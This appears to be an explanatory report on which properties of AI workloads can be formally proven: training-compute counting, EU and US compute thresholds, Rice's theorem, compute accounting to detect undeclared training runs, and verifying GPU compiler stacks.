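# Which properties of AI training and inference workloads can be formally proven

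## What it means to prove something about an AI workload

An AI workload is a program that trains or runs an AI model, together with its inputs, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the chips that execute it. Outsiders often have reason to check what a workload did. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) to train, so a regulator needs to know how much computation a training run used. A customer who pays for a large model would like to know that the provider has not quietly substituted a smaller one. They mostly have only the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures, with no independent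 technical means of checking.

A formal proof would be a much stronger answer, because it shows that a precisely stated claim follows from stated assumptions, and a machine can check it line by line. Chip designers have used such proofs routinely for decades. *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposes an ambitious plan for bringing them to AI. Chips would run a program only after checking a proof that it meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must or must not do.

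Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. The author of a program ships it with a proof, and the recipient's machine checks the proof before running the program. Early uses were modest, such as showing that a program never applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. Tegmark and Omohundro want the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres to work this way, and a global industry standard that requires it of all powerful hardware. The rules they have in mind range from simple ones, such as making a program expire on a set date or a chip stop without a steady supply of digital tokens, to very broad ones, such as guaranteeing that an AI system never invents a bioweapon.

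The plan has four tasks: discovering an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and finding the proof. Humans keep control of the specification, and AI systems do most of the rest. Nobody would have to understand the finished program or its proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows linearly with the length of the proof. On this view, it would be safe to accept both code and proof even from a hostile AI, provided it did not also write the checker.

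Tegmark and Omohundro thought neural networks were too messy to verify, so in their plan AI tools would first extract the knowledge inside a network and rewrite it as ordinary code, which could then be proved. Today's workloads are overwhelmingly neural networks, and the proposal largely leaves open what anyone can prove about them.

### What the chip would need

Building such a chip would first require a specification in a formal language with every term defined. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that some specifications are easy to write, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They don't claim that "don't drive humanity extinct" is easy to specify, and critics of the plan have mostly focused on this problem.

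The chip would also need the program in a form that defines mathematically what every instruction does, down to how the arithmetic rounds. For AI, the program has to include the weights. The same few thousand lines of code will run a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on which weights they load, and a proof about the code alone would not distinguish the two. The remaining requirements are the proof, a checker, some rule about who may change the specification, and a physical arrangement that keeps unchecked code away from the arithmetic units.

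That last item is a matter of engineering rather than logic. Tegmark and Omohundro liken the chip's guarantees to laws of physics, which no software could break. The comparison holds only if the physical chip matches its mathematical description, and they list a framework for such hardware among the unsolved problems. They also cite an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip charges up each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. Even a correct proof about the software would not rule out this kind of attack.

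Nobody has built the chip, and the nearest later design is more modest. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, "guarantee" processor, which monitors the data and instructions going in and out and signs statements about them. Like the 2023 plan, the concept began with rules that the device would enforce entirely by itself. Petrie and colleagues came to think this infeasible for early versions, partly because many safety properties are hard to define precisely enough for a device to evaluate. Even counting operations on the chip is some way off. Ansari classes it as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for the chips to spread widely enough to matter.

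### Resource, provenance and behaviour

People ask for proofs of very different things, and it helps to sort them by what the claim is about.

A resource property concerns how many operations, how much memory or how many parameters a workload uses, as in "this training run will take fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP". A provenance property concerns where something came from, as in "these weights are the output of the training run that the developer declared". A behavioural property concerns what a model outputs or what someone can make it do. An example is "no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes this model print this particular string", where a token is a word or part of one.

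Unlike the other two, provenance depends on past events. Two weight files can be identical even though one came out of a training run and the other is a stolen copy, so no analysis of the files can show which is which. Proving provenance therefore requires a record made at the time. This record is often a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds its maker to a file or dataset without revealing the contents.

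Real claims often mix these kinds. The claim "This model took less than a certain amount of compute to train" is about both resources and history, since the verifier must know which computations went into the model. Petrie and colleagues propose signed receipts in which each chip reports how many FLOP it contributed to an intermediate result. The receipts accompany the results, and at the end the devices add up the FLOP and disclose only that the total fell below the limit.

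### Four kinds of assurance

In everyday speech, "proof" can mean many kinds of evidence. At least four kinds are available for AI workloads, and they have different bases.

A machine-checked proof covers every possible run of a program, but it is a statement about a mathematical object. It holds for a real system only if the checker rejects false proofs, the compiler translates the program faithfully, and the chip executes instructions as its manual describes. The checker, compiler and chip are part of what is called the trusted base. Good design can make the trusted base small, which is why a 300-line checker is attractive, but can't eliminate it. A proof also doesn't protect against a specification that forbids the wrong thing, because it shows only that the program meets the specification as written.

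A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that someone carried out a stated computation correctly, and it hides private inputs such as a company's weights. Unlike a machine-checked proof, it usually concerns one execution, showing that a particular model gave a particular output on a particular input. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) stress in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it certifies only the relation that the prover encoded. If that relation doesn't specify which model ran, a valid proof is no evidence of which one did. The encoding also changes the computation somewhat. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model's numbers into integers or fixed-point values, so the proof applies to the converted model. The trusted base consists mainly of cryptographic assumptions and the software that checks the proof, and does not include the chip's manufacturer.

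Attestation relies mainly on trust in the chip's manufacturer. An attestation is a statement of which software a chip has loaded, signed by the chip with a secret key. Producing one takes few extra resources and barely slows the workload. A verifier who relies on it has to believe that the manufacturer built the chip honestly, that nobody has extracted the key, and that the protected part of the chip has no exploitable flaw. Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it works correctly, so a valid attestation can describe a program full of bugs.

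A statistical test runs the system on a sample and generalises from the results. If 3,000 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, a tester can conclude with about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one prompt in a thousand from the same source would produce one. This conclusion does not extend to an attacker, who does not draw prompts at random and may be looking for a failure that occurs on only one prompt in a billion. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that tests can show the presence of problems but never their absence. That is true of claims that no input will ever cause a failure, but a good sample may be enough for a tester who only needs a failure rate under ordinary use.

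These methods are more useful together. A machine-checked proof that a program never exceeds its budget does not show that any computer ran the program. An attestation that a given chip loaded exactly that program connects the proof to a real machine, but it adds the chip vendor to the trusted base.

### Rice's theorem

People often cite Rice's theorem, a result from the early 1950s that builds on the halting problem, to argue that trying to prove anything about AI is hopeless.

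A question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that whether a program will ever stop on a given input is undecidable. Suppose that an algorithm H could always tell. Then a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program p, uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and then loops forever if H predicts that p halts and stops if H predicts that p loops. When D runs on its own text, it stops if H predicted that it would loop, and loops if H predicted that it would stop. H is wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists.

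The logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this from halting to program behaviour in general. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written. In modern terms, its theorem is that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

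The proof takes a few lines. Let the property be "on some input, the program prints a certain forbidden string", and suppose that an algorithm C decides it for every program. Let B be a program that has the property, for example one that prints the string at once whatever its input. Take any program A and any input i, and write a new program T:

```
T(x):
    run A on input i, and discard whatever it prints
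    run B on input x
```

If A halts on i, T then behaves exactly like B, so T has the property. If A runs forever on i, T never reaches its second line and prints nothing, so T lacks the property. Running C on the text of T would therefore determine whether A halts on i. No algorithm can do that for all A and i, so C cannot exist. The same argument applies beyond the forbidden string to any property that B has and an endless loop lacks. If the endless loop has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead.

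The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, and Rice noted at once that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". The chip that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine does not need a general method. It checks the proof that came with the program, and does not run the program if the proof is missing or has a faulty step. The drawback is that some good programs would not run because their programmers could not find a proof, but this does not make the approach impossible.

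### Running time is undecidable too

Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Two programs can compute the same function, one in a second and the other in a year, so the theorem does not cover running time. Questions about resource use can also be undecidable, however, so analysis cannot always settle them.

Gajser (2013), in *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, runs in constant, polynomial or exponential time. The core of the argument is to turn any machine M, started on a blank tape, into a second machine M′ that uses its own input only as a clock. On an input of length n, M′ simulates M for n + 1 steps and then stops, but if M halts before the time is up, M′ loops forever. So M′ finishes within n + 1 steps on every input exactly when M never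 halts. An algorithm that could always verify the time limit n + 1 could therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

A fixed numerical limit, however, can be checked. Gajser shows that "at most five steps on any input" is decidable, because a machine that stops within five steps cannot read past the fifth symbol, so it is enough to run it on every input up to five symbols long. The same method works in principle for a limit of 10²⁵ steps, but it is impractical because the inputs would be up to 10²⁵ symbols long. If the question is only about one run on one known input, we can run the program and count its steps, stopping if it passes the limit. But this check can take as much computation as the run itself, and it doesn't give a regulator the answer in advance.

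Restricting how people write a program can make its operation count provable. If every loop has a number of repetitions fixed before the program starts, and every array has a known size, the number of operations can be calculated by multiplication and addition. Much of AI meets these conditions. Engineers can express a training step as a computation graph, a network of operations on tensors (arrays of numbers) whose shapes are all known. Resource claims about AI workloads are therefore often provable, but this is because the programs are written in a restricted form. A training script whose stopping point is determined during the run has no such count until someone imposes a cap.

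Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue from Rice's theorem that developers should build AI systems on architectures guaranteed to halt. But guaranteed halting does not by itself make a system's behaviour decidable. For example, a program can take a number n, simulate some machine M for n steps, and print 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it prints 1 for some n means deciding whether M ever halts, which is the halting problem. Rice had already observed that his theorem still holds when the programs are limited to the primitive recursive functions, which always finish. Behaviour becomes decidable when the inputs are also limited to a finite set.

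### A fixed network on bounded inputs

Unlike an arbitrary program, a trained neural network has a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, and accepts inputs only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. If the randomness in its outputs is switched off and the length of its answers is capped, any exact question about what it outputs is decidable by trying every input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) concedes that exhaustive search works for any one fixed finite structure, though its argument about systems that rewrite themselves is deeply pessimistic.

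The search can be too large to carry out. Take the earlier claim that no prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes a model print a particular string, and suppose a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are about 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible prompts. Gumbau Mezquita compares the problem to chess, a finite game with a definite answer that nobody can reach by enumerating its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Better methods than enumeration exist for some networks and some properties. But in the worst case, questions about even one fixed structure are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists for such problems.

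Tegmark and Omohundro also use finiteness to argue for their plan. They reason that because a computer has finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find the violation. This reasoning is sound for a completely specified finite system, but it doesn't limit the length of the proof. The only proof of a true property might be a list of every case, and no chip could check a proof with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ lines.

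Proving things about a given network is difficult because of the resources a proof takes and, quite often, because there is no exact statement to prove. Rice's theorem isn't the source of this difficulty, though it does apply when the system is open-ended, for instance when a model works as an agent with unlimited outside storage and can write and run its own programs.

### Three questions for every claim

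Whether a claim about a workload is provable comes down to three questions, and a claim can fail on any of them.

Proving a property of a workload requires an exact statement of that property. "Fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP" leaves open whether the total includes abandoned runs or later fine-tuning, but a drafter can settle such questions by definition. "Safe" is harder to define. Petrie and colleagues remark that malicious intent "is not a technical property observable on-chip", and the same is true of most of what people fear from a model.

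Whether anyone can practically decide if a claim about an AI workload is true depends heavily on the kind of assurance required. According to Xia and colleagues, a zero-knowledge proof of a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters takes nearly 15 minutes to generate. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a common, efficient form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, roughly a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking such proofs takes seconds at most.

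Proofs also differ in what the verifier must trust, and trusting less often takes more computation. A customer who wants to know which model produced an answer can trust the company that made the chip and get an attestation with almost no extra computation, or can avoid trusting that company by using a cryptographic proof, which takes more. Two rival states may be unable to agree on a chip maker they both trust, in which case attestation may not be an option for them.

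## Counting operations, memory and parameters before a program runs

If a developer writes a planned training run as a computation graph with a fixed number of steps, anyone who has the graph can add up the FLOP used by each operation and check in advance a claim that the run will stay under 10²⁶ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above that level.

Matrix multiplications account for nearly all of the arithmetic. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix produces mn numbers, each a sum of k products. Each number takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the whole multiplication takes about 2mkn FLOP. In a language model, the first matrix might hold 4,096 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, and the second might be a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix of weights. Multiplying them takes 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 11,008 FLOP, or about 369 billion, regardless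 of the values in the matrices.

Training also runs the graph backwards to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error. For a layer with input X, weights W and output Y = XW, the backward pass starts with a matrix G, which has the same shape as Y and holds the effect of each number in Y on the error. It then computes XᵀG, which shows how to change the weights, and GWᵀ, which goes to the previous layer. Each product takes 2mkn FLOP, so the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass, and one training step through this layer takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP.

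*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) precisely defines this kind of count. Its "algorithmic FLOPs" include the multiplications and additions that the mathematics requires but exclude the instructions a chip uses to find addresses or run loops, so the count is the same on any hardware.

Parameters are even easier to count. The weight matrix in the example has 4,096 × 11,008, or about 45 million, parameters, and adding up the sizes of all the weight tensors gives the model's exact total.

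### The 6ND rule

The three matrix products in the example take 6 × 45 million × 4,096 FLOP, which is six FLOP per parameter per token. Adding up the layers gives about 6ND FLOP for training the whole model, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixteenth of 10²⁶.

The 6ND rule usually undercounts slightly. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each token with the others in its context. Attention multiplies tensors that contain no weights, so 6ND does not include it. A standard transformer layer that represents each token with d numbers has about 12d² parameters, so it uses about 24d² FLOP per token in the forward pass. With a context of n tokens, attention adds at most 4nd FLOP per token. When n equals d, that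 is at most one sixth extra, or one twelfth if the program skips comparisons with later tokens.

For real models the gap can be small. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. Meta trained that model mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and the gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts. A proof that a run stays under a limit needs an upper bound, so it should count the attention operations at the longest context the program allows. In the 70-billion-parameter example, this doesn't change the conclusion unless the contexts are extremely long.

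### Peak memory

Memory is harder to count because a program reuses it as it runs. A tensor is live, meaning it has to stay in memory, from the operation that produces it until the last operation that uses it. For any given order of operations, an analyser can add up the sizes of the live tensors at each step and take the largest total.

With two bytes per number, the input in the example takes 34 megabytes and the weights and the output take 90 each, so the multiplication needs about 214 megabytes. A program that only answers prompts can then discard the input, but a training program has to keep it to compute XᵀG in the backward pass. Keeping inputs like this one is a large part of why training needs more memory. According to *Colossal-Auto* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), training a model with 10 billion parameters can take more than 80 gigabytes even with one example at a time.

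Hestness and colleagues define a graph's memory footprint as the lowest peak memory use that any valid order of operations can achieve. Finding the best order can be very hard for a large graph, but the peak for any valid order is an upper bound on the program's memory use if the program follows that order. The definition covers only the tensors that pass between operations, so a bound for a real chip must also allow for the scratch space that each operation uses.

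### When the count depends on the data

These sums are exact only if every shape is known in advance. In *SoD²*, Niu, Agrawal and Ren (2024) sorted the operators in ONNX, a common format for neural networks, by how much an analyser can know about their outputs beforehand. For matrix multiplication, the input shapes determine the output shape. For some operators, such as one that produces a range of numbers, the output shape depends on the input's values. For "if" and "loop", the output shape is known only after the program has run that step.

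An upper bound is still possible if the program caps input lengths and loop repetitions. An analyser can carry an unknown length through the graph as a symbol, derive a formula for resource use, and then substitute the largest length allowed. It can count whichever branch of an "if" uses more, and multiply the resource use of a loop's body by the maximum number of repetitions. Some software for running models on phones similarly reserves memory for the largest possible input, or runs every branch and discards the results it doesn't need. This is wasteful, and Niu and colleagues cut memory use by 27 to 88 per cent compared with four existing systems, largely by tracking shapes more precisely. Worst-case bounds can be similarly loose.

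Text generation in reinforcement learning is a common example. A model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, but the length of each answer isn't known beforehand. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. An answer of at most 32,000 tokens from a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, plus attention. Multiplying this total by the number of answers gives an upper bound for generation, which will be far too high if most answers are short.

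Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The data determines which experts run, but the number of experts per token is usually fixed, so if they are all the same size, the number of operations is fixed too. Erben and colleagues therefore use only the active parameters as N in the 6ND rule. If the number of experts per token can vary, an upper bound has to use the maximum.

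Recomputation creates two correct operation counts for the same run. To save memory, a training program can discard most of the forward pass's intermediate results (the activations) and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass once raises the count from 6ND to 8ND, a third more. The literature calls the count without repeats "model FLOP" and the count with them "hardware FLOP", and a specification has to state which of the two it limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

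Existing software does much of this counting. The profiler in *Colossal-Auto* works on programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI library that normally builds its graph only as a program runs. The profiler traces the program without doing the arithmetic, tracking only each tensor's shape and number format, and adds up the FLOP and memory. Liu and colleagues tested it on more than a dozen models, including GPT-2, and describe the memory estimates as very close to what the models used when run.

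A close estimate is good enough for planning a run, but it can still be slightly too low. Hestness and colleagues had to profile 100 to 500 random training steps of each model and average them, since the steps of their speech and translation models varied in length. An average can't serve as an upper bound either, because some steps exceed it. A provable limit needs an analyser that never underestimates. That limit applies to the computation graph, so someone still has to show that the compiled program matches the graph.

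### How the European Commission counts

Regulators have accepted much less than a proof. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, describe two methods for estimating training compute and let developers use either one or a method of their own.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed in FLOP per second, and their utilisation, which is the average share of that peak they achieved. For example, one language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. With an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

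The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Erben and colleagues report that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20 and 60 per cent, which would put the same run anywhere from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. But a chip can't exceed its peak speed, so setting utilisation to 100 per cent gives a true upper bound. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, and at peak 16-bit speed a cluster of that size would need 71 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A shorter 16-bit run could not have crossed that limit, whatever the program was. The chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts all operations equally, so a verifier who doesn't know the number format should use 36 days as the minimum.

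The architecture-based method counts the operations in one forward and backward pass and multiplies by the number of passes. For large dense transformers (those that use all their parameters for every token), the Commission accepts 6ND. It counts a model as large enough if its parameter count is well above one twelfth of the context length in tokens, which is true of practically every language model. By the arithmetic given earlier, the context length should be compared with the model's width, which in a large model is millions of times smaller than the parameter count.

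Whichever method developers choose, they must believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent and must document their assumptions. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 70-billion-parameter example would stay below the threshold, since 6.3 × 10²⁴ plus 30 per cent is 8.2 × 10²⁴.

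The two methods often disagree by more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both figures and use the geometric mean, which is within about 20 per cent of each figure when the two differ by that factor. They also suggest that a regulator could treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would catch crude lies, but a developer could understate a run by a factor of five and still pass by adjusting both figures to match.

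### What counts as training

Both methods require a decision about which computation belongs to the run, and this is in dispute. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the law) includes the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model.

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes computation used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments that only taught the staff something, recomputing activations, and training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning.

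Erben and colleagues would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating synthetic text that could be reused to train other models meets neither condition, so they would leave it out, though they acknowledge that the law mentions it. An auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it, and they see no reason to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. But a developer could then do a great deal of computation in advance, as data generation, and keep it out of the total.

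Reinforcement learning does meet their conditions, because the model generates its own training material as it learns. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so counting only the weight updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation.

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also exclude it if the teacher no longer changes, but they would count the compute used to run the teacher while it guides the student. Under either rule, a company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a teacher that it never releases and report a much smaller figure for the student.

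The largest numerical disagreement is about models built from other models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up the compute used to train all the weights that went into it, giving 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default use the largest single figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that combining models mostly reuses existing abilities. They admit that this could let developers hide computation.

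Until the parties agree on one of these rules, the claim "under 10²⁶ FLOP" can be true of a model by one rule and false by another. Detailed rules are also harder to check from outside, because a record of how busy a chip was doesn't show whether it was generating data or updating weights.

### From one run to all of them

Sixteen runs of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP total just over 10²⁶. If each run starts from the weights the previous one produced, the final model's total training compute exceeds the limit, even though a valid proof shows that every run was far below it. To rule this out, the developer has to make a closed-world claim, which is a claim that nothing happened beyond what it declared. No analysis of the declared programs can establish this, because the claim is about programs the verifier has never seen.

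The main proposal for checking such claims is compute accounting. A set of chips can do a limited amount of work in a month, and if declared workloads account for nearly all of it, too little capacity is left for a large secret run. Petrie and colleagues would check that the work recorded in signed receipts from their guarantee processors adds up to the data centre's capacity. The processors could also confirm that a chip had been idle.

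*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips. The first is to compare the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared workloads should have taken. The second is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, with a limit on how much recomputation the developer may do. The third is to compare patterns, such as the rise and fall of power over time, with those the declared workloads should produce.

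All three have to work without a simple measurement of how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. The number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy also varies, depending on factors such as the number format and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day.

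Suppose the developer in the example used 16,384 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation. The run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken about 13 days. A verifier who assumes that a competent team reaches 50 per cent would expect nine days, and an honest developer would have to account for the other four. If the verifier assumes 35 per cent instead, a developer who secretly reaches 50 per cent could use the four spare days to perform another 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier assume high efficiency and help honest developers reach it, with compensation if necessary.

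Unexplained compute also grows with the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size xAI reached in 2024, can do about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 50 per cent utilisation. If a verifier accounted for 90 per cent of that, the rest would still be enough for a secret run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for all but about 6 per cent of the cluster's compute.

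The declared workloads must also be genuine. A developer could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of operations that the chips never performed, and use the time for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates, rerunning random parts of the declared work, and checking the code for useless operations. They consider the last check the hardest. Petrie and colleagues note that adding up FLOP from receipts could also miss earlier computation if a developer brings in its results disguised as training data. They think this problem is probably solvable.

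A simpler version relies on cloud companies, which already record what their customers use. Under the scheme in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), each provider would calculate every customer's FLOP with the kind of formula used in the European Commission's hardware-based method, check the result against the hours it billed, and report twice a year to accredited auditors or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Providers would probably have to share information, because a customer could avoid notice by splitting its work among several of them. The scheme also offers little protection when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm.

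*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes inspecting a random sample of chips instead of accounting for all of their time. Software built into each data-centre chip would occasionally save a copy of whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. Developers would keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. For each saved copy on an inspected chip, the developer would have to produce a matching transcript, and the developer and inspectors would check that the training it describes would have produced those weights. The inspectors could then see whether the run broke any rules, and a copy with no valid transcript would point to a hidden run.

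The sample can be small. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the developer's chips, and each of those chips saved at least one copy during the run, inspecting 44 chips at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding one that took part. This is a probability rather than a proof, and it holds only if the chips' logging software resists tampering, possibly by a state.

Inspectors can only sample chips that they know about, so Shavit would also track chips from the factory onwards. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to find. The plan could not detect training runs small enough to use only these chips and consumer hardware, which it deliberately exempts. Compute accounting has the same weakness, because the declared workloads and the total capacity would both leave out a data centre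 that the verifier doesn't know about.

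## Whether the chip runs the program that was proved

Before a chip can run a training step, several programs translate the step's computation graph into machine code, and outsiders can't inspect all of these programs. A proof about the graph applies to what the chip runs only if every translation preserves the graph's meaning or someone checks the resulting machine code.

The layer from the previous section multiplies a matrix of inputs by a 4,096-by-11,008 matrix of weights. The developer writes this as one line of Python, using PyTorch or Google's JAX. A graph compiler, such as PyTorch's TorchInductor or Google's XLA, rewrites the resulting graph of operations into a faster equivalent, for example by merging several operations into one. If the model is too large for one GPU, another program splits the graph among many GPUs and adds steps for exchanging results between them.

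Each piece of the graph then becomes a kernel, a short program that thousands of GPU threads run at once. Some kernels come from the open-source language Triton, some from engineers writing in CUDA (Nvidia's extension of C++), and some from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. CUDA, Triton and several other kernel languages compile to PTX, which *Racer* (2026) describes as Nvidia's "stable virtual instruction set". Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, turns PTX into SASS, the machine code for a particular generation of chips.

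| Layer | Who writes it | Is the source public? | Is the meaning public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training script | The model's developer | Rarely, for leading models | Yes, in the PyTorch or JAX documentation |
| Graph compiler | Mainly Meta and Google | Yes | Yes, mostly in prose |
| Distribution plan | The developer, with libraries such as Megatron-LM | The libraries are | Yes, if the library can export the plan as a graph |
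| Triton and CUDA kernels | Engineers, compilers and AI systems | Often | Yes, mostly in prose |
| cuBLAS kernels | Nvidia | No | Partly, but not the order of the arithmetic |
| PTX | Kernel compilers, to Nvidia's definition | Anyone with the kernel's PTX can read it | Yes, with some ambiguities |
| ptxas and its output, SASS | Nvidia | No | Nvidia does not fully document SASS |
| The chip | Nvidia | No | Only what the manuals cover |

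Most of the closed parts of the stack are at the bottom, and every kernel passes through them. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the assembler may reorder a sum. If a program ships without machine code, the driver assembles it at load time, so a driver update can change the results of an unedited program.

Compilers make mistakes, and testing misses some of them. At Google, one pass through the XLA test suite involves well over a million test executions, but *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that some wrong translations still get through. The researchers fuzzed the version of XLA for Google's own chips, meaning they compiled large numbers of unusual programs and compared the results with a reference. This led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, with another 103 findings under review.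 The worst kind of bug produces a program that finishes running but outputs wrong numbers, which can look like an ordinary unstable training run. Google's engineers could read all of the compiler's source code, which outsiders can't do with ptxas.

### Proving the compiler or checking its output

One remedy is to prove the compiler correct, with a single proof that covers every program it compiles. The model for this is CompCert, a C compiler. It has a machine-checked proof that if the source program never does anything C leaves undefined, the compiled program behaves only in ways the source allows. The proof shows that each stage of the compiler preserves the program's meaning, and it covers floating-point arithmetic, including rounding.

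Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of expert work, and someone has to update the proof whenever the compiler changes. *TorchProbe* (2023) notes that this is a particular problem for AI compilers, which are still changing quickly.

The other remedy, translation validation, leaves the compiler unproved and checks each compilation afterwards. A checker translates the source and the output into logical formulas. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for an input that would make the output behave in a way the source does not allow. If the solver proves that no such input exists, this compilation is correct. If it finds one, the engineers have a concrete example of the bug. If it runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

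Validation suits a closed compiler well because the checker doesn't need the compiler's source code, though it does need exact definitions of the languages the compiler translates between. Nvidia could therefore keep ptxas secret and still let outsiders check its output, but it would have to publish a full definition of SASS.

### Graph rewrites and distribution plans

Researchers have used both remedies on parts of the path from graph to chip. At the graph level, XLA's algebraic simplifier applies 175 rewrite rules, each of which replaces a piece of the graph with an equivalent that needs less computation. The rules are supposed to work for tensors of any size and rank (number of dimensions), so testing a few cases can be misleading. For example, a program can shorten a list by keeping the first half or by keeping every second entry, starting with the first. If it then overwrites everything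 after the first entry with zeros, both methods give the same result, so a rule that swaps one for the other is correct for lists. In a two-dimensional table, the corresponding operation overwrites only the entries outside the first row and first column. The two methods leave different entries in that row and column, so the rule is wrong for tables.

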